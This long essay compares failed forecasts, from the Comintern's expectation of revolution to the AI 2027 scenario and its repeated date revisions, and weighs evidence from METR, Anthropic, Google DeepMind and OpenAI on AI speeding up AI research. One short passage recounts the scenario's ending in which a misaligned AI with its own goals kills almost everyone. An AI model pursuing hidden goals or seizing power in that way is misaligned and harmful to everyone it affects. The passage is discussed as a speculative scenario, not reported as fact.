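*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) is no longer a safe example of how people respond to a failed prediction. In it, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group near Chicago who expected a great flood and a rescue by flying saucers. They reported that when neither came, the believers became more convinced and began seeking converts. Kelly's *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) uses newly opened archives to argue that the group had sought converts well before the date, and that afterwards its leader recanted and the members dispersed. Kelly also found that the researchers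 had interfered, in part by faking psychic messages. He adds that several later studies of failed prophecies found that recruiting or conviction declined, and that historians overrate the staying power of such groups because those that collapse leave little to study.

The Comintern's persistence has more ordinary explanations. Many members who stopped believing left, as the high turnover suggests, and the leaders expelled others. Those who remained in senior posts belonged to an organisation that could survive repeated failed forecasts because the Soviet state backed it.

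### The Seventh Congress, 1935

The change began outside Germany. In February 1934 French workers answered a threat from the far right with a general strike, and Austrian socialists took up arms against their government. Georgi Dimitrov, a Bulgarian communist whom a German court had acquitted of setting the Reichstag fire, came to Moscow that spring convinced that the Comintern's hostility to social democrats was a mistake. Others resisted him, and the Comintern postponed its congress from 1934 to the summer of 1935. By then Soviet interests also favored a change. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty of mutual assistance with France in May 1935, and it made little sense for French communists to keep treating their government and its socialist supporters as the same kind of enemy as Hitler.

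The Seventh Congress met in Moscow from 25 July to 20 August 1935. Dimitrov told the delegates that communists were now prepared to "defend every inch of bourgeois-democratic liberty". For the moment, he said, workers had to choose between bourgeois democracy and fascism. Communist parties could seek agreements with social democratic leaders, join broad alliances called popular fronts, and in some conditions even enter governments. The Comintern also wanted to merge the two workers' parties in each country, but only if the socialists accepted revolution and the dictatorship of the proletariat.

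Part of the forecast changed as well. Thorez said that soviet power could not be the French party's immediate goal, because only a small minority of the people shared its convictions. The congress warned in one resolution against "dangerous illusions" that the fascist dictatorship would collapse automatically, which quietly corrected the belief that had most harmed the KPD. But the same resolution called the victory of fascism insecure and said the forces of revolution were growing throughout the world. The social democratic theory that only war or outside help could bring Hitler down turned out to be correct, but Wilhelm Florin, speaking for the KPD, said that communists would have to combat it.

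Individual speakers admitted mistakes. Pieck said that the KPD had called Brüning's government fascist while underrating the Nazis, and that it had been wrong to cut itself off from social democratic workers. Franz, another German delegate, said the party had concentrated on fighting the SPD when it should have been fighting the Nazis. Rajani Palme Dutt of the British party conceded that communists had tended to call almost anyone outside their ranks fascist. An Austrian delegate went further and said it was simply not true that socialist leaders were traitors and their followers revolutionaries.

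These admissions concerned how the parties had applied the policy. Pieck still said that "class against class" had strengthened the parties, and he blamed its failures on "defective application" and a distorted understanding of it. The congress endorsed the ECCI's political line and practical activity, so the verdict of April 1933 stood. It then listed the shortcomings of "a number of sections" (member parties). Near the end of a long sentence, it added that the ECCI had been slow to help them.

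John Campbell, a British delegate, complained that Pieck's report on the ECCI's work had not examined the policies its plenums had laid down. The British party had been told for two years that a resolution on strike tactics was right in every detail, and Campbell asked whether the ECCI could leave all the responsibility with the parties. Yet even he began by saying that nobody at the congress would deny that the decisions had been correct as a whole. Pieck replied that the ECCI shared responsibility for the shortcomings, and that "perhaps" it had not always dealt with them promptly and vigorously enough.

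The frankest statement came after the congress, when Manuilsky told party activists from Moscow and Leningrad that the leadership had preferred to explain every failure by saying that the parties had not carried out its decisions. He said the leadership had in fact paid little attention to whether anyone could carry out its resolutions, and had repeated them in identical terms while the situation changed. The ECCI's letter of April 1932, which blamed the parties for failing to recruit factory workers, is a good example. But in the same speech Manuilsky defended Stalin's claim that social democracy and fascism were twins. He later argued that the long struggle against the social democrats had been necessary because the communists could not have proposed unity without it, an argument that made even the change of policy evidence that the old policy had been right.

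The votes were again unanimous. Pieck had told the plenum of December 1933 that the working class could be united only by destroying social democracy's influence, and 20 months later he was recommending agreements with the social democrats. There were excellent reasons for the change, but the Comintern changed its tactics without asking how it had come to be wrong, and it was no better prepared to notice its next mistake. Degras observes that when Stalin made his pact with Hitler in 1939, the parties had to deny, and did deny, everything they had been telling people for five years.

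### Why the Comintern made the forecast and kept it

Degras thinks the turn of 1928 was largely a result of the struggle inside the Russian party. Stalin was forcing through rapid industrialisation and collective farming, and the new line helped him drive out Bukharin and the foreign leaders connected with him. Two facts support this view. Most of Stalin's objections to Bukharin's draft theses concerned which communists and social democrats to attack, and the charge of "right deviation" spread to anyone who doubted the forecast. McDermott and Agnew also connect the turn with Stalin's campaign, though they give Soviet foreign policy a larger part in the attacks on social democrats. Degras doubts that the policy served the Soviet state at all and suggests it may have harmed it.

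The factional explanation works better for 1928 and 1929 than for the years that followed. Bukharin had lost by the summer of 1929, yet the Comintern kept its forecast and its tactics until after Hitler's victory. Degras argues that the Soviet leaders had lost interest, noting that they left the ECCI to men of the second or third rank. This is plausible for most countries but less so for Germany, where Stalin and Molotov intervened personally over the Prussian referendum of 1931. More likely, the policy had become hard to abandon because anyone who proposed a change would have sounded like the people the Comintern had just expelled.

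The historians Nicholas Kozlov and Eric Weitz take the economic argument more seriously. In a 1989 article on the origins of the Third Period, they traced it to Bukharin's theory of capitalism and to conditions in Weimar Germany. The timing supports this, since Bukharin was speaking of a third period in late 1926, well before Stalin turned on him. Varga's unemployment figures and Germany's dependence on American loans were also real grounds for expecting trouble, which did come. But this explains only the economic part of the forecast, not the belief that a crisis would bring workers over to communism.

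Many communists also welcomed the change because the united front had disappointed them. Cooperation with other parties had ended in defeat in Germany in 1923, in Britain in 1926 and in China in 1927. According to Degras, the Comintern had adopted the united front because its first hopes of revolution had failed, then gave it up because it failed too. These defeats help explain why communists stopped trusting social democrats, but not why they expected revolution soon, since three defeats in five years could just as well have persuaded them that it was a long way off.

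Some of the pressure for the line came from members, which may help to explain why it took hold. The clearest case is the British communists who wanted to go further than the ECCI. In Germany, the Berlin shootings of May 1929 made many people bitter towards the SPD. Degras says, however, that most parties adopted the policy reluctantly and lost many of their moderate leaders over it. By 1933 some members opposed the line. Thorez told the Thirteenth Plenum that French communists were proposing joint election lists with the socialists, and that some accused the leadership of "playing into the hands of reaction". The central committee rejected their proposals and kept the line.

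These explanations fit together reasonably well if each covers a different part of the story. Economic analysis gave the Comintern grounds to expect a crisis, and past defeats made its members ready to fight the social democrats. The struggle in Moscow probably did most to turn a debatable forecast into one that nobody could question, and this best explains why the forecast lasted so long.

### Whether a political forecast can be a forecasting error

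If Stalin's allies adopted the forecast mainly to ruin their rivals, it may seem unfair to judge it as a prediction, since people who never believed it were not mistaken about the future. The Comintern's leaders did not yet see a revolutionary situation in 1930 and 1931, and this caution is some evidence that they did not fully believe the forecast.

But the KPD's conduct suggests that its leaders believed much of what they said. A party that privately expected years of Nazi terror would have hidden its records and prepared its members to work underground. Richter's account of what the KPD expected from a ban implies that the party did too little of this, and Piatnitsky wrote that most members "were not prepared for such unprecedented mass repression". The leaders risked their own safety on the belief that Hitler's government would be weak or short-lived, which is hard to explain if the forecast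 was only a slogan.

Other people used the Comintern's 1928 claims as a forecast, whatever its leaders in Moscow believed or intended. If a German metalworker left the established union in 1930 because he had read that revolution was near and social democracy was finished, he was relying on a prediction, and it was wrong.

They do affect the remedy. Sincere forecasters who turn out to be wrong can improve by stating dates, keeping score and studying their misses. These practices would not have helped the Comintern much, because Varga had already tried some of them and had to defend himself for it. The communists needed people who could say that the forecast was failing without losing their posts. For the same reason, the Comintern's record is poor evidence of how well honest and independent forecasters could have predicted the events of 1933.

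## AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit, published *AI 2027*, a forecast with the dates and numbers that the Comintern's had lacked. In it, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI becomes far better than people at every kind of mental work by about the end of 2027. They invited rebuttals and planned prizes for rival scenarios. They have since moved their dates several times, both earlier and later.

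Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024 after a public dispute. Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and Thomas Larsen had worked on AI safety and policy. Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

Kokotajlo owed much of his reputation to a 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, reviewed the essay with him. He had foreseen that training runs would cost over $100 million, that the United States would restrict chip sales to China, and that AI assistants would arrive in 2026. But he had expected new chip factories too soon, expected a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet into political camps, and underestimated the number of chatbot users.

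### The steps of the scenario

Lifland summarised the scenario on the AXRP podcast, in the episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Through 2025 and 2026, AI agents steadily improve, especially at writing code. By early 2026, they make software progress at the leading company 1.5 times as fast as it would be with humans alone. In early 2027, they come close to automating coding, and China steals the company's model, which tightens the race between the United States and China. AI then takes over the rest of the research, and each generation helps build a better one. About a year after coding is automated, the company has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

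AI 2027 has two endings. In one, a committee of officials and company leaders votes to keep racing despite signs that the AI has goals of its own, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, they slow down for a few months and survive, partly through luck. The authors thought the first ending was more likely. Lifland said they included the second partly because a single ending might have made them look more confident than they were.

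AI 2027's forecast, like the Comintern's, depends on several steps happening in order. AI first has to learn a programmer's whole job. It then has to learn the rest of a researcher's job, including how to judge which experiments are worth running, a skill forecasters call research taste. Finally, these AI researchers have to speed up progress even as new ideas get harder to find and computing power for experiments remains limited. A failure at the second or third step would leave the world with excellent programming tools but no sudden leap to superintelligence, much as Germany in 1932 had a depression but no revolution.

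### Most likely year or median

AI 2027 was named for a year earlier than its authors' median forecast at publication. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 5 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029, and the rest later or never. The most likely single year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 25 per cent, and the median falls in 2029. Forecasts of this kind usually have a long tail of late dates, so the most likely year tends to come before the median.

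Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the team began writing in 2024. By publication it had moved to 2028, as Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year and because changing it would have been a nuisance. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

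Alexander gave a probability, but he gave it in a blog post, and the scenario's title gave only a year. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario's opening page saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. By then many readers had taken the title as a prediction.

### From time horizons to dates

The first timelines model relied heavily on measurements by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that gives the same tasks to AI models and skilled humans and times the humans. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. According to the online analysis *METR Time Horizons*, the doubling time among more recent models is about three and a half months. In its November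 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR added that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster needs the present horizon, the horizon at which AI could replace programmers, and the doubling time. The waiting time is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed:

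waiting time = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

If AI's present time horizon is one hour and the required horizon is 2,000 hours, about a year's work, the horizon must double eleven times. That would take almost six and a half years if each doubling takes seven months, or three years and eight months if each takes four.

The AI Futures Project also thought the doublings might speed up. In one version of the model, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, so if the first takes four months, eleven take only 27 months.

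In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of this curve. Even an infinite number of such doublings would take only 40 months, ten times as long as the first, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon on a fixed date. AI's present abilities therefore have little effect on the forecast. If the horizon in the example were one minute instead of one hour, the steady trend would take about two years longer to reach 2,000 hours, but the accelerating one would take only six months longer. Titotal thought the authors had given too little reason for choosing such a curve, and found that a graph they had shared did not show their model's output.

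The authors accepted that the graph was wrong. They defended the curve by arguing that people can keep working on a project of almost any length, so an AI that fully matched them would have no finite time horizon, and the trend must bend upwards at some point. This argument is reasonable, but it does not show when the bend begins, and the forecast date depends on that. Lifland himself had distrusted the model. Its median date for a "superhuman coder" was December 2028, but he had put his own median at 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

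The underlying measurements have held up fairly well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every treatment tested of the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but with a doubling time of four months, that would shift a forecast by only about five months.

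A more serious problem is that equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI. Rising from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than rising from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises fairly steadily with length, so the objection applies less to the recent part of the trend.

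### Objections to the story

SE Gyges, another pseudonymous critic, criticized the story more than the arithmetic. Gyges argued that nobody knows how much a better coding model speeds up research, because researchers can already queue experiments on a cluster and stop the failures automatically. Gyges also argued that benchmark scores are weak evidence of usefulness, because companies train their models to score well on them. Other complaints were that most white-collar jobs vanish in the story with hardly any consequences, and that the piece reads like a business plan for OpenAI, with China as the villain.

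A reader defending the scenario replied that its supplements allow for the first point, since automated coders take over only the coding, and people must still design the experiments and find the computing power to run them. The same reader thought the few months between the job losses and the story's climax were too short for widespread disorder. On China, the authors had written that they hoped the story would not come true, but this does not answer a complaint about how others would read it.

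Gyges had called the productivity gains so far "relatively marginal" and hard to measure, but by late 2026 that was out of date for at least one leading company. The doubts about research judgement have held up better. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR recently asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The second step of the scenario depends on skills like these.

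### The later dates of winter 2025–26

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model and a new milestone, the Automated Coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median forecast was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

In January 2026, newspapers reported that the group had pushed its forecast back to 2034. That date was for superintelligence, not the Automated Coder. It fits Lifland's figures, since he expected superintelligence about two years after the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo expected a gap of about one year, so his figures put superintelligence around late 2030.

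The reports therefore compared the most likely year in a story with roughly the median date from its more cautious forecaster. Kokotajlo's own dates had moved by about two years, not seven. Still, critics could fairly point out that the group now expected the main events of *AI 2027* well after 2027.

### How the authors graded the scenario

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario with what had happened. For each quantitative prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated how fast reality was moving relative to the scenario. Overall, it was moving at about 0.65 times the scenario's pace.

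The individual results varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5 per cent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the company reached a valuation of $500 billion four months later than predicted. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace the authors had intended to predict, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the faulty graph.

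At 65 per cent of the scenario's speed, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so they revised the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their approach is close to Trotsky's rule of treating a forecast as a working hypothesis, but they also calculated how much to adjust the forecast for a given error.

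By July 2026 they thought the pace was about 75 per cent, and in August they gave a range of 70 to 90. Part of this rise may have come from leaving the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, out of the August grading. The figure also depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75 or 84 per cent.

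The average also hides slow progress on the measure that matters most to the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research, which in early 2026 stood at only 17 per cent of the prediction. One critic objected that benchmark scores and data centres were raising the overall figure. The forecasters replied that the leading companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction. Revenue is good evidence that people find AI useful, but much weaker evidence about whether AI is improving itself.

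The political predictions were less accurate. In the scenario, China has merged its AI projects and put a huge effort into computing power by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project conceded in August that this did not seem to have happened. It also said its biggest error was its forecast of public interest in AI, which had not risen in the survey it had chosen.

### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

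The table gives the three forecasters' medians for the Automated Coder. Brendan Halstead joined the published forecasts in August.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | late 2029 | | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid 2028 | | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained the April change. New models had kept to the faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years of work to one.

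METR's data supported the first change, but the second was a judgement about where to set the requirement, which no data could settle. On a steady trend, the second change also has the smaller effect, because dividing the requirement by three removes only about 1.6 doublings, or just over six months.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to rely less on this finishing line. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift is currently 2, that the excess doubles every five months, and that the required uplift is 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date of May 2028. His final median was six months earlier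 because the full model allows the trend to speed up and he also weighed other evidence.

The weak point in Kokotajlo's calculation is the present uplift, or how much AI helps programmers today. An earlier METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's own staff in April gave an average of 4. Using 1.2 in the calculation moves the Automated Coder to about May 2029, and using 4 moves it to about September 2027, 20 months earlier.

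Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that three methods, based on uplift, time horizons and company revenue, gave nearly the same date. But the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if different people had made each estimate independently. The group admitted that an unconscious wish to confirm existing views might have influenced their choices. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, although Lifland had already seen those of the simple uplift model.

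A single median does not show how uncertain the forecasters were. Kokotajlo put a 10 per cent chance on the Automated Coder arriving by January 2027 and a 90 per cent chance on it arriving by April 2030. Lifland's corresponding dates were June 2027 and October 2070. If the Automated Coder had still not arrived by 2035, an observer could call Kokotajlo's forecast badly wrong, but not Lifland's.

### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

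On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week study inside Anthropic. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic had invited METR and was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

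The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3.

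METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, but thought other causes had probably mattered in late 2025. This is plausible, since new training methods can speed up progress without help from AI. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

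Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of ambiguous material they cannot see. METR did at least disclose this, whereas the Comintern suppressed Bukharin's draft without explanation.

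There is some support from Anthropic itself, which said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. She also showed that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers:

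- Progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
- Researchers need both labour and experiments to find better methods. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments stays fixed, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

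Anthropic's staff told the company that AI made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. The match also doesn't confirm that progress has risen by a factor of 2, because Cotra's calculation assumes that it has. If the factor is 1.4, the required boost to labour is far smaller.

### The November 2026 forecast

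Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. At this milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Because it comes after the Automated Coder, the change was larger than a comparison with the August table suggests. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI could do all white-collar work by the end of 2027 ranged from 35 to 65 per cent, and the group called for a pause.

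They inferred from METR's report that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. The arithmetic is roughly that the rate of progress had risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at under 4 per cent. They acknowledged that the model had been wrong and listed possible reasons, but did not reach a firm conclusion.

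When a result is so unlikely under a model, the model may be bad, the measurement may be bad, or both. The group mostly concluded that the model was bad. The possibility of a bad measurement deserves more weight than they gave it, because the same arithmetic with METR's lower figure of 1.3 gives a speed-up from AI of only about 1.24, which would have been far less unlikely under the model. The true figure could also be well above 1.7.

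One of their new methods shows how much their forecast depends on this number. They used the old model but kept only the simulated futures that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027. This is a sensible way to learn from METR's estimate if it is right, but if it is too high, the method has selected the small minority of futures in which AI improves fastest and discarded the more realistic ones. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

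The simpler methods depended less on the old model. Extending the recent growth in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending the share of tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027. Extending the staff's own reports of their productivity gave mid-2028. Most of these methods leave out further acceleration from automation, which would make the dates earlier. But nearly all draw on evidence from one company, so they are not independent confirmations.

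The group estimated that AI's effect on research was now five months ahead of the scenario, although in February it had been the measure furthest behind. Either the effect changed remarkably in nine months, or nobody can yet measure it well. Lifland and colleagues wrote that they had published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that their modelling might contain errors.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed that the dates should move earlier but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He wondered why forecasters were so sensitive to a few points on one graph when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. His criticism is that the group may have moved too far in November and may also have started too late.

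### The assumption of no slowdown

The November forecast assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. The AI Futures Project settled on this condition only in August. Until then, its documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Part of the difference between the earlier and later dates may therefore come from a change in what the forecasters were predicting.

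The condition matters because a slowdown is possible. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. If companies or governments slow progress and there is no Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, the forecast will not have failed, because its condition will not have been met. Trotsky made a similar defence in 1921, when he said that people had to carry out the revolution, but Lifland and colleagues stated their condition in advance. But they have not said how large a slowdown would count as substantial, and people will probably argue about it if 2027 ends without the milestone.

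### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported very different results in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to extra computing power and organisational investment.

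This fits METR's lower figure of 1.4, which includes other developers' models. It does not refute METR's higher estimate, since the two companies may use AI differently and Anthropic may be further ahead in automating its research. It also shows that the first step of the scenario can advance far without the third. If AI writes most of the code and progress stays steady, something else, such as experiments or human judgement, is limiting the pace.

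Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true if AI's help has only kept progress steady as ideas became harder to find, or if the change came after the October figures. But October's report contained measurements, and Kavukcuoglu gave no comparable number in the interview. An executive also has commercial reasons to describe rapid progress. If AI is now speeding up DeepMind's research, the company's index should begin to rise faster than its previous steady rate.

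## Company leaders, researchers and superforecasters: who was too early and who too late

Executives at AI companies have for years predicted when advances in AI would arrive, and some of their dates have passed, as have some from academic researchers and professional forecasters. The executives were mostly too early and the others mostly too late, but the size of each error depends on what the forecaster meant, which few of the executives defined precisely.

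### Amodei on AI-written code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", but said only that in twelve months it "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". A photo caption in Fortune (2025) omitted the "may" and reported him as saying that AI would write all code within a year.

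Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. After six months The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, how the prediction had held up, and Claude gave it an "F". In October 2025 Amodei told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When the interviewer pressed him, he said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

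The most careful outside check came that month in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Redwood, an AI safety non-profit, drew on Amodei's statements and on private conversations with Anthropic staff. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared code. The share was probably closer to 90 per cent if it included every script that someone ran once and threw away. On the usual meaning of "writing code", the forecast had failed even at Anthropic, where it was most likely to come true.

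Redwood also worked out how badly Amodei's forecast had failed. It read his words as a 65 per cent chance of success within six months, and so a 35 per cent chance of a miss. A sceptic who had put the chance of a miss at 80 per cent would have given the actual result a little over twice the probability that Amodei did. A reader who had trusted the two equally should now trust the sceptic over Amodei by about 70 to 30, a small shift that one good forecast could cancel.

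The share kept rising. In January 2026 Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* put it at 70 to 90 per cent, but used the looser measure of code written "with Claude Code assistance". By May, 14 months after the forecast, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Amodei was right about the direction at his own company, but the rise took more than twice as long as he had said.

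His forecast was further off for other companies. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) put the share of code written by AI at most other businesses at about 20 to 40 per cent. John Gruber, who had saved the quotation for a year expecting it to look foolish, decided in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that 90 per cent might well be true by then, but he offered no count. There is still no good count of the AI-written share. In November 2026 Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding tools, found Claude Code's marker on 17.5 per cent of new public pull requests (proposed changes to code) on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. That is a minimum, because it covers one tool and misses unmarked and private work.

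A high share of AI-written code is also weaker evidence of productivity than it seems. Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90 per cent of the code, since AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. One reader objected that engineers still have to check what they merge, and expected at least a fourfold gain. Anthropic later reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* called the real productivity gain unclear.

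Amodei had something to gain from the forecast, because Anthropic had launched Claude Code the month before. Redwood was more troubled by his reluctance to admit the forecast had failed than by the failure itself. Anthropic asks the public to believe its warnings about dangerous AI, and that is harder when its chief executive calls a failed forecast "absolutely true".

### OpenAI's research intern

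In October 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company expected to have AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, The Information reported. More advanced AI researchers were to follow by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

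Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the results and judged whether it had succeeded. The ECCI had judged itself in much the same way in 1929. But OpenAI published figures that outsiders could use against it, and nobody lost a post for doing so.

Most of the September figures measure how much OpenAI's staff use AI agents. By mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. This shows that researchers find them worth running, but not how often they succeed. OpenAI reported that success rates were generally rising. It also said that over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

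In November OpenAI estimated that agents working without help completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

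These tasks take a working day at most, but the definition mentions tasks of a few days. Agents did worse on the longer tasks, so they probably fail more often still on tasks that take a few days. If an "intern" is a system that usually finishes such work alone, OpenAI's figures do not show that it has one. But the definition allows for human direction, which human interns also need, and sets no success rate. OpenAI also gave no figure for how often human interns finish the same tasks. The claim is defensible as OpenAI worded it, mainly because the definition is loose enough to be easy to meet.

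The rise since March may also overstate the improvement in the models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers changed what they delegated, so they may have learned which jobs to hand over. The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. The trade was hypothetical, but the answer suggests the agents are more useful than a 35 per cent success rate implies.

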